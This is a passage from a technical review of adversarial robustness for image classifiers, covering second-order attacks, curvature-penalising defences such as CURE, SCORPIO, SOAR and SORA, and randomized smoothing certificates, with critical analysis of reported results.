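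SOAE may still beat AutoAttack, but these problems make the claim weak without an independent test. Qian and colleagues trained all the networks themselves, so other researchers cannot check the figures against the public leaderboard. Running SOAE on a few RobustBench models would be a better test, because an eight-point advantage over AutoAttack on an ordinary adversarially trained model would be easy to see.

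### Comparing attacks on equal terms

SOAE computes many more gradients than PGD, although Qian and colleagues emphasise that it needs fewer than four iterations to match PGD with 7 or 20. Each SOAE iteration takes one gradient for g, one for Hg and one for each basis vector. With the recommended thresholds on CIFAR-10, that is 67 to 119 gradients per iteration, so three iterations take 201 to 357, compared with 20 for 20-step PGD.

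AutoAttack is a stronger baseline on this measure. Its standard version runs APGD for 100 steps, then runs targeted APGD for 100 steps on each of nine wrong classes. If an image is still classified correctly after both, AutoAttack has computed about 1,000 gradients for it before FAB and Square Attack begin. Extra gradients alone may not explain a win over AutoAttack. But Qian and colleagues also report that SOAE took an hour longer than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

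*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) makes a fairer comparison. It uses curvature only to choose PGD's starting point and includes the extra gradients in the attack's total. One version starts along a rough estimate of the Hessian's top eigenvector from one round of power iteration. It subtracts the two gradients, as the finite-difference formula requires, whereas Li and colleagues drop one of them. The other version uses BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that builds an approximate inverse Hessian from differences between gradients.

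One experiment used a CIFAR-10 network trained with unusually strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With the computation of five PGD iterations, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 7.11%, the eigenvector start to 4.82% and the BFGS start to 3.60%. Curvature therefore made the attack stronger when computation was very limited, but ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to less than 0.1% when given 100 iterations. This was a single, unusual network that was not adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show how much curvature would help against models that are harder to attack.

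The choice of loss can matter more than the use of the Hessian. Lee and Chandrakasan found that ordinary networks are often so confident that the cross-entropy loss is close to zero and its gradient is inaccurate. They therefore computed the loss for the second most likely class instead of the correct one. On one CIFAR-10 network, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They gave ordinary PGD additional random starts so that both attacks had the same number of attempts. So when a second-order attack beats a first-order attack that uses a different loss, the improvement could come from the loss rather than from curvature.

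A fair test would give the second-order and first-order attacks the same loss, starting points and number of gradient evaluations, and would tune both step sizes. It should also use a modern first-order attack such as APGD, since plain PGD with a fixed step is easy to beat. SOAE's published comparison does not meet these conditions.

The recent ballot-reading study and Teymourian and colleagues' training method both still take their attack directions from the gradient. Some new black-box attacks use curvature more.

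### Estimating curvature from queries

A black-box attacker who can read the model's scores but not its gradients can estimate both slope and curvature from the same queries. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, evaluate the attacker's objective f at randomly shifted points x + μu, where u is a Gaussian vector and μ sets the distance. If b is the average of the values, the two estimates are approximately:

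gradient ≈ average of (f(x + μu) − b) · u / μ

Hessian ≈ average of (f(x + μu) − b) · uuᵀ / μ²

The matrix uuᵀ is the same for u and −u, so averaging keeps the curvature term, which opposite shifts cancel in Li and colleagues' attack. The average estimates the Hessian of a blurred objective, but the estimate is noisy because the Hessian is very large and the attack makes few queries.

Qiu and colleagues' method, ZoVH, reduces the noise by reusing queries from earlier iterations, then takes a step based on a regularised inverse of the estimated Hessian. They attacked a small MNIST classifier and measured the average number of iterations needed for a successful attack over ten runs.

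| Method | Uses curvature | Reuses queries | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient estimate | No | No | 1,629 |
| HiZOO | Yes | No | 1,045 |
| ZoAR | No | Yes | 538 |
| ZoVH | Yes | No | 536 |
| ZoVH | Yes | Yes | 403 |

Curvature reduced the number of iterations by a quarter in the comparison between ZoAR and ZoVH with reuse, which best isolates its effect. Estimating curvature also takes less extra work here than in a white-box attack, because ZoVH uses queries that the gradient estimate already needs. In the table, ZoAR needs about half as many iterations as HiZOO without using curvature, so curvature is not always the largest factor. The evidence comes from a single easy dataset, and the comparison doesn't include Square Attack.

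Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoGrad*, found no benefit from adding Hessian information to their attacks. They train a small neural network to predict the gradient of the objective from queries, and EvoGrad² adds a Hessian term to make the prediction more accurate. On a suite of artificial test problems, the Hessian term reduced the average number of evaluations from 51,859 to 44,712. In attacks on image classifiers, both versions reached the same success rate and distortion, but EvoGrad² took seven hours instead of six. They also tried scaling the gradient by the inverse Hessian, as Newton's method does, and found this less effective than using the Hessian to correct the gradient estimate.

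## Does training against curvature make a model harder to attack?

Penalising curvature makes networks harder to attack than ordinary training does, but there is little evidence that it works better than adversarial training. Under PGD, a network trained with one such method, SOAR, was 13 points more accurate than an adversarially trained one, but it was 21 points less accurate under an attack with a different loss. Curvature has been more useful for preventing a failure of the faster, one-step form of adversarial training.

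### Why a defender wants a nearly linear loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work out how curvature affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Take a classifier with two classes, and let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes. If the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian is positive, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that succeeds in the quadratic model has a length of at least

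(‖g‖/λ) · (√(1 + 2λc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The bound is exact when the gradient g lies along the top eigenvector. In that case, with ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 when λ is close to zero, 0.5 when λ is 4, and 0.25 when λ is 24.

The formula shows that upward curvature makes a given slope more dangerous. This doesn't contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because the formula applies to losses with the same slope, and a linear model with a steep slope is still easy to attack.

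Low curvature also narrows the gap between a network's accuracy under single-step and multi-step attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced its curvature, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

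### Penalising changes in the gradient

That result left open whether low curvature causes robustness or just accompanies it. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, in a method called CURE (curvature regularisation). They add this term to the training loss:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂

The term is roughly h²‖Hz‖², so it grows with the curvature along z. Penalising curvature in every direction would require computing many gradients, so they set z to the sign of the gradient, which tends to be a direction of high curvature. They fine-tuned ordinary networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested them against 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

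| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovers most of the benefit of adversarial training and needs fewer gradients per update. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients. It left the WideResNet with 44.5% accuracy, compared with 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD, so they found no sign of gradient masking. However, these tests predate AutoAttack. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) report that they could not reproduce the results with either the public code or their own.

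### SCORPIO

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, penalise the rise in loss that a second-order attack would cause. Their method, SCORPIO, adds

r · (L(x + v) − L(x))

where v approximately maximises the quadratic model q within the budget and r is a weight. To find v, SCORPIO starts from a gradient step and uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Each iteration computes the slope of the quadratic model, g + Hv, finds the point in the permitted region that lies furthest along it, and moves v part or all of the way there. The method needs no step size and no projection.

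SCORPIO is closer to ordinary adversarial training than its derivation suggests. It estimates Hv as (∇L(x + hv) − g)/h. If h = 1, the estimate of g + Hv is ∇L(x + v), the gradient at the shifted point. If r = 1, the term −L(x) cancels the ordinary loss, and the network trains on L(x + v) alone. With both settings at 1, SCORPIO is adversarial training with a first-order attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts searched values between 0.5 and 1.5 for both settings.

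SCORPIO still performs well for the amount of computation it needs. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained with one Frank-Wolfe iteration, which takes two gradients, kept 65.97% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 62.81% for a network trained on three-step PGD examples. The test attack used the margin between class probabilities instead of the cross-entropy loss, which makes it harder for robust models to withstand. SCORPIO was usually slightly less robust than training on ten-step PGD examples.

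### SOAR and the choice of attack

SOAR, short for second-order adversarial regularisation, penalises an estimate of the worst loss increase in the quadratic model. Maximising a quadratic over an ℓ∞ box is NP-hard, so Ma and colleagues replace the box with the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it. For d inputs, the penalty is

((dε² + 1)/2) · ‖Mz‖₂

where z is a random Gaussian vector and M is the Hessian with one extra row and column that hold the gradient, and a 1 in the corner. A finite difference supplies the product with the Hessian.

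They present the average of this penalty as an upper bound on the increase (apart from a constant). The proof, however, mistakenly equates the average length of Mz with the Frobenius norm of M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. That norm equals the square root of the average *squared* length, which is larger than the average length. If M has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the average length is about 80% of the norm.

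Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 with SOAR and compared it with the same network trained on PGD examples. The perturbation budget was 8/255. SimBA is a black-box attack that uses the model's confidence scores. The last four rows are the attacks that make up AutoAttack.

| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.95% | 80.64% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 42.86% |
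| PGD, 1,000 steps | 54.69% | 42.17% |
| SimBA | 68.57% | 47.27% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 53.40% | 41.57% |
| Square Attack | 35.94% | 47.84% |
| Targeted FAB | 20.22% | 39.68% |
| Targeted APGD, logit ratio | 18.25% | 38.99% |

An evaluator who stopped after the first five rows would have concluded that SOAR was clearly better. SOAR also passed some of the usual checks for gradient masking, since extra PGD steps barely lowered its accuracy and a black-box attack did worse than PGD. The gap between attacks is even larger under an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, where SOAR kept 56.89% accuracy under 100-step PGD but 0.97% under targeted APGD.

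Qian and colleagues report a similar drop for a ResNet18, from 56.06% under PGD to 19.66% under AutoAttack. This may not be independent evidence, because their clean and PGD figures match those for the ResNet-10 to two decimal places.

### Why low measured curvature can mislead

A model can lower its measured curvature by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary. Suppose a classifier has one input and two classes, its score is w times the distance from the boundary, and a correctly classified image lies at distance 1. Raising w from 2 to 20 reduces the curvature of the loss at the image by a factor of about 500,000, but an attacker still has to move the image the same distance to cross the boundary.

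| w | Probability of a wrong label | Slope | Curvature | Predicted distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | 0.0000008 | 1,300 | 1 |

At w = 20 the loss is almost flat around the image and rises steeply only near the boundary. A quadratic model built at the image contains no information about that rise.

When Ma and colleagues computed SOAR's penalty at the clean images, the network's average confidence reached 99.99%. It kept 89.24% accuracy under PGD, but adversarial examples made on a separately trained ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 2.86%. On average, only 1,043 of the 3,072 gradient entries were non-zero, so PGD had little gradient information to use.

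The final version of SOAR first moves each image to a one-step adversarial example, where the model is less confident, and computes the penalty there. This raised accuracy under the transferred examples to 79.25%. But the model's average confidence on clean images was still 97.7%, compared with 70.3% for the adversarially trained network. High confidence weakens attacks that use cross-entropy but not those that use the logit ratio, which would explain much of the pattern in the SOAR table.

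Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, partly mask gradients, or rely on too loose an approximation. They argue that masking can't explain all of its robustness, because the model kept 35.94% accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. That argument is reasonable, but the remaining robustness is less than adversarial training provides.

A penalty computed at training images also does not limit the curvature elsewhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead penalises a provable bound on the whole network's curvature. Another alternative is to choose activation functions with lower curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this largely prevents robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on new images declines as training continues.

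### Training on second-order adversarial examples

Qian and colleagues replaced the PGD examples in adversarial training with examples from their own attack, SOAE. They call this second-order adversarial training, or SOAT. The table compares SOAT with training on seven-step PGD examples.

| Network and data | Clean, PGD-trained | Clean, SOAT | AutoAttack, PGD-trained | AutoAttack, SOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
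| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 80.64% | 85.47% | 40.59% | 45.98% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.83% | 86.38% | 42.62% | 47.53% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet-100 | 78.26% | 84.50% | 48.66% | 52.99% |

If the reported results are right, SOAT improves both clean and robust accuracy by four to six points. On MNIST, though, the SOAT-trained ResNet18 was less accurate under AutoAttack than the PGD-trained one (39.10% versus 49.10%).

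The baselines make these gains hard to trust. Qian and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet18 has the same accuracy as Ma and colleagues' ResNet-10, to two decimal places, on clean CIFAR-10 images, under FGSM and under PGD. Ma and colleagues averaged their figures over three training runs of a smaller network without batch normalisation, so a chance match is very unlikely. If Qian and colleagues took the baseline from that paper, part of SOAT's apparent advantage under PGD may come from the larger network. Qian and colleagues' MNIST results for SOAR also repeat four of Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures.

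SOAT also uses far more computation, because one SOAE iteration needs at least nine times as many gradients as the whole seven-step PGD attack used in training. A fair comparison would give the first-order attack more steps or restarts.

In the same tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained with SCORPIO was almost seven points more accurate than the PGD-trained one under PGD attack, but about one point less accurate under AutoAttack (39.27% against 40.59%).

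### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on ten-step PGD examples takes eleven gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one to update the network, while one-step training takes two. But one-step training can suddenly fail, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy does not fall, so tracking it does not reveal the failure.

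As with the degenerate global minimum described earlier, the network makes the training attack fail but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Teymourian and colleagues examined a network that had overfitted to FGSM steps of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM steps of 2/255 but remained high under steps of 6/255, a pattern they call epsilon overfitting. The network had learned to keep the loss low near the end of the training step, but the loss was high closer to the image.

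A quadratic loss can show how this happens. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises by 8α − α², where α is the step size in units of 1/255. A full step of 8 leaves the loss unchanged, so the problem doesn't show up in training, even though a step of 4 raises the loss by 16. PGD finds this peak because it takes short steps, and a one-step attack could find it too if it used the curvature to set its step size.

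Random starting noise often prevents the failure, but not on every dataset. Other remedies penalise changes in the gradient, which usually requires extra computation. SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step length instead.

### PertAlign

To detect the failure early, Teymourian and colleagues measure how far the gradient turns during the attack. Their measure, PertAlign (perturbation alignment), is the cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after the step:

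PertAlign = cos(∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + δ))

Here x′ is the image with random noise added and δ is the attack step. For a step of size α in a direction v, they prove that when α is small

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient g. The step changes the gradient from g to about g + αHv. The part of Hv along g only changes the gradient's length, and the perpendicular part turns it. The angle is about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖, and the cosine of a small angle is one minus half its square. If g has length 10 and the perpendicular change has length 1, PertAlign is about 0.995.

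PertAlign can therefore miss curvature along the gradient. In the quadratic example, the slope shrinks steadily from 8 to 0 over the first four units, but the gradient's direction does not change until after the peak.

In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. An older measure, GradAlign, began to fall at the same time, so in that run PertAlign gave no earlier warning, but it had the advantage of needing less computation.

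### SORA's adaptive step

SORA (second-order adaptive) uses a related quantity to set the step length. Let p = sign(g), and let g′ be the gradient after a step of size α along p. For a quadratic loss that curves downwards along p, the best step length given earlier equals

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

In the example above, the slope is 8 before a step of 8 and −8 after it, so the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is −1 and the formula gives the correct peak, α* = 4. If the ratio is 1 or more, SORA uses the longest step allowed.

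For each batch, SORA works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to each pixel and compute the gradient g.
2. Draw a separate step length for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and α*, and move the pixel by that amount in the direction of p.
3. Compute the loss at the new point and update the network. The same backward pass, extended to the input, gives g′.
4. Update a moving average of the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁.
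5. Use this average to set α* for the next batch, with an upper limit of 2ε.

In step 5, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, to make training more stable. Teymourian and colleagues say that this does not affect the derivation if the constant is small, but it changes the result. In the example, SORA would choose a step of about 2.6 instead of 4. The rule shortens the step when the loss bends downwards, but it no longer finds the exact peak. With ε = 8/255, it shortens the maximum step only when the average ratio is below about 0.68.

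Teymourian and colleagues call this second-order information "free" because it takes no extra forward or backward passes. One-step training already computes g for the attack and runs a backward pass for the update. SORA continues that backward pass to the input to obtain g′. To avoid extra passes, it has to estimate curvature from earlier batches, which have different images and slightly older network parameters. The estimate is a single number shared by the whole batch, and the attack's direction still comes from the gradient's sign, so SORA uses much less curvature information than a trust-region attack.

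### SORA under AutoAttack

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA with AutoAttack, which avoids the main weakness of SOAR's PGD evaluation. The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. N-FGSM adds stronger noise to one-step training, and AAER penalises adversarial examples whose loss is lower than the original image's.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
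|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On the PathMNIST tissue images, SORA prevents a near-total collapse. On ImageNet-100, it beats AAER by only 1.4 points in robustness, but by nine points in clean accuracy. All the methods used the same settings across datasets, which favours a method that adjusts itself. But Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for several competitors and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

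Teymourian and colleagues also removed parts of SORA to see which ones mattered. On PathMNIST, the full method kept 45.56% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.23% without the adaptive step length, but only to 45.35% without the random step length for each pixel. The randomness therefore contributed little on this dataset, although they stress the value of varied perturbations. The adaptive rule matters less on CIFAR-10, where it rarely shortened the step.

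## How does random noise yield a certified bound?

Adding heavy random noise to two nearly identical images produces two nearly identical distributions of noisy images. So if a classifier puts most noisy copies of an image into one class, a small enough perturbation cannot change which class is most frequent. Randomized smoothing uses this fact to compute a certified radius. Between February 2018 and February 2019, three research groups proved successively larger radii from the same class frequencies.

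Smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input x. An ordinary network, the base classifier, labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. Let p₁ be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the most frequent class, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. These are frequencies of predicted labels, which can differ widely from the network's softmax probabilities. The certificates below depend only on p₁, p₂ and σ, so they work for any architecture.

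The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 784-pixel MNIST image with σ = 0.7, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 20, while the certified radii are around 1 or 2.

### PixelDP

The first of the three certificates came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a computation on a database. PixelDP, their defence, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised computation has the privacy property with parameters β and γ if, for any two inputs x and x′ within a stated distance and any set S of outputs,

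P(output for x is in S) ≤ e^β · P(output for x′ is in S) + γ

An attack can then lower the top class's probability by roughly a factor of e^β at most, and raise another class's by the same factor. The top class stays on top if

p₁ > e^(2β) · p₂ + (1 + e^β) · γ

Gaussian noise provides this property for perturbations of ℓ2 length up to σβ/√(2 ln(1.25/γ)), as long as β is at most 1. The defender searches for the β and γ that meet the condition and allow the longest perturbation. (PixelDP averages the network's scores instead of counting labels, but the argument is the same.)

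Any further computation on a private output is also private, so the noise can go after the first layer or in a small network in front of the classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues used the second option to certify Google's Inception network on ImageNet without fully retraining it. The network reached 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The radii are small partly because of the limit on β. Even if every noisy copy is assigned to the same class, the formula gives a radius of at most 0.57σ.

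### The Rényi certificate

Li and colleagues kept the noise and replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

Here P/Q is the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q give to an outcome, and E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. The order α, a number above 1 unrelated to an attack's step size, sets how much weight large ratios get. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal.

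The proof compares the divergence an attacker can create with the divergence an attacker needs. Suppose x′ lies at an ℓ2 distance r from x, and let t be how far the noise moves x in the direction of x′. All other directions cancel, and the ratio of the two noise densities is exp((2rt − r²)/(2σ²)). Averaging its α-th power over the Gaussian t and taking the logarithm gives the divergence between the noisy versions of x′ and x:

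D_α = αr²/(2σ²)

This divergence measures the difference between noisy images, whereas the certificate concerns labels. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to both distributions can never increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the label frequencies at x and x′ is therefore at most αr²/(2σ²) for any network. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) uses the same inequality to analyse noise added at any layer, and extends the analysis from Gaussian noise to the wider exponential family of distributions.

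A lemma supplies the divergence the attacker needs. Among all label distributions in which the original top class no longer leads, it finds the closest to the original one. That distribution ties the top two classes and leaves the others in their original proportions, and its divergence is

−log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2m), where m = (½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α))

Here m is a generalised mean of p₁ and p₂, and for α = 2 it is the harmonic mean. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, m is 0.31 at α = 2. The closest distribution in which the top two classes tie is about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, at a divergence of 0.33.

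If αr²/(2σ²) is below the required divergence, the perturbation cannot change the top class. Solving for r gives a valid radius for each order α, so the certificate uses the largest:

L = the largest value over α > 1 of σ · √(−(2/α) · log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2m))

When p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, only 2m remains inside the logarithm, because p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. At α = 1.5, m is 0.225 and −log(0.45) is 0.80, so the radius is 0.5 × √(1.33 × 0.80), or about 0.52. No other value of α gives a larger radius to two decimal places. PixelDP's best radius in the same case is about 0.20.

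### The tight ℓ2 radius

A divergence reduces the difference between two distributions to one number, which loses some information. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this loss by considering the worst possible base classifier. Of all classifiers that put noisy copies of x in the top class with probability p₁, this is the one that puts noisy copies of x + δ in that class least often.

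The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, gives the answer. The worst classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, placed so that a share p₁ of the noisy copies of x falls on the near side. Shifting the image by δ lowers that share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, the top class keeps its majority while this exceeds one half, which means while ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p₁). For any number of classes the radius is

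R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

For p₁ = 0.9, Φ⁻¹ is 1.28, so the example gives 0.64. The worst-case formula also shows how cautious the two older certificates are.

| Certificate | Radius | Lowest possible share of the top class at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.20 | 81% |
| Rényi | 0.52 | 60% |
| Tight | 0.64 | 50% |

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p₁ and p₂ alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p₁ and p₂ whose smoothed prediction changes. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the smoothed classifier, such as its gradient, which *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses.

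R equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example if the base classifier is linear with two classes. A neural network is usually not the worst case, so its smoothed version may be robust to perturbations larger than R.

### Laplace noise and the ℓ1 norm

Li and colleagues accept that the newer ℓ2 radius is larger, but argue that its proof is hard to extend to other norms because it needs noise that is the same in every direction. Their own proof extends easily. Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially with the absolute size of the change, replaces the Gaussian. As α grows without limit, the divergence between the noisy images becomes ‖x − x′‖₁/λ, where λ is the scale of the noise, and the divergence required becomes −log(1 − p₁ + p₂). The ℓ1 radius is

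L = −λ · log(1 − p₁ + p₂)

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives a radius of 1.61λ, compared with 1.10λ from PixelDP's condition for Laplace noise. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the exact worst case for Laplace noise under an ℓ1 budget and gets the same radius when there are two classes. The Rényi bound is therefore tight in this case, although it is not tight for Gaussian noise.

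Laplace noise isn't always the better choice against ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ2 length of a perturbation is never more than its ℓ1 length, so Cohen and colleagues' radius is also a valid ℓ1 radius. With two classes and the same standard deviation per pixel, the Laplace radius is larger only when p₁ is above about 95%. (The comparison assumes that the network classifies both kinds of noisy image equally well.)

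### Sampling error

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so in practice every certificate relies on samples. If 90 of 100 noisy copies land in one class, the true probability might well be lower than 0.9. Certificates usually account for this with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which here gives a lower bound of 0.84 with 95% confidence. Using that bound reduces the tight radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.64 to 0.49.

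Cohen and colleagues certify an image as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p₁ from that count, and use one minus the bound as the upper bound on p₂.
4. If the bound on p₁ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p₁). Otherwise abstain.

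The fresh copies are needed because choosing the winner and measuring its lead on the same samples would exaggerate the lead. Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The theorem is exact, so this chance comes entirely from sampling.

The number of samples also caps the radius. If the classifier assigns all n copies to one class, the lower bound on p₁ is ρ^(1/n), where ρ is the permitted chance of error. With 100 samples and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.97 and the tight radius is 1.89σ, even if the true radius is infinite.

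| Samples, all in one class | Largest radius at 95% confidence | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.89σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.75σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.43σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 4.01σ | 3.81σ |

Because of this cap, plots of certified accuracy decline gradually and then drop suddenly to zero. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes part of the drop to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more conservative than its stated confidence requires. It proposes a randomised version whose error rate exactly matches the stated one.

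Li and colleagues handle sampling less carefully. They use 95% intervals, multiply the resulting accuracy by 0.95 to allow for wrong certificates, and report that 100 samples are enough. Multiplying by 0.95 is not a valid correction in general. If no test image were robust at some radius, up to 5% could still receive false certificates, and the multiplication would reduce that only to 4.75%, not to zero. The error matters little when most images are robust.

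The certificate also covers only the majority vote. Li and colleagues state that one noisy copy is enough if the user only wants a label. But with p₁ = 0.9, a single copy's label differs from the majority label 10% of the time, and an attack at the Rényi radius could raise that to 40%. Cohen and colleagues instead take a vote and abstain when it is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who cannot change the majority can still make the vote close enough to cause many abstentions.

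### Stability training and the choice of σ

The radius is large only if the base classifier is accurate on very noisy images, and ordinary networks are not. Lecuyer and colleagues found that leaving the noise out of training reduced certified accuracy to nearly zero. They train on noisy images with the correct labels, as do Cohen and colleagues.

Li and colleagues use stability training, an existing method that adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

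loss on x + w · D(f(x), f(x′))

Here x′ is x with Gaussian noise added, f gives the softmax probabilities, D is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, and w is a weight. The second term penalises the network for changing its output in response to noise, which tends to widen the gap between p₁ and p₂. The combined defence is called STN, for stability training with noise. It needs no adversarial examples, so training takes far less computation than adversarial training.

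Li and colleagues report clearly higher certified accuracy with stability training than without it, and say that it generally works better than training on noisy images alone. The network was vulnerable again when they removed the noise at test time, and they do not claim that stability training makes a network robust by itself.

Choosing σ involves a trade-off. For fixed class probabilities the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also makes the images harder to classify. Suppose p₁ is 0.99 at σ = 0.25 and falls to 0.85 at σ = 0.5. The tight radius then falls from 0.58 to 0.52 although the noise has doubled. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the cost in ordinary accuracy, using the best of their noise levels for each radius:

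| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

Classifiers can tolerate more noise on larger images. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier that does this can therefore handle twice the σ on an image with twice the height and width, which doubles its certified radius.

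### Li and colleagues' results

On MNIST with σ = 0.7, Li and colleagues report at least 51% accuracy under any attack with ℓ2 norm below 1.4. Their certified accuracy was higher than PixelDP's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as expected from the formulas.

The MNIST figure cannot come from 100 samples per image with the confidence intervals the paper describes. Even if all 100 noisy copies received the same label, the Rényi formula would certify a radius of only about 1.1 at this noise level, and the tight formula about 1.3. The Rényi formula needs at least 400 samples, all with the same label, to certify 1.4. Either the experiment used more samples than the paper calls sufficient, or it did not apply the intervals as described.

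They also compared STN with a method by Wong and colleagues, which proves bounds by following the possible perturbations through the network's layers. This method can use a single network or a cascade of several. The radius is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, certified | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, single | 43.5% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
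| Wong, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| STN | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

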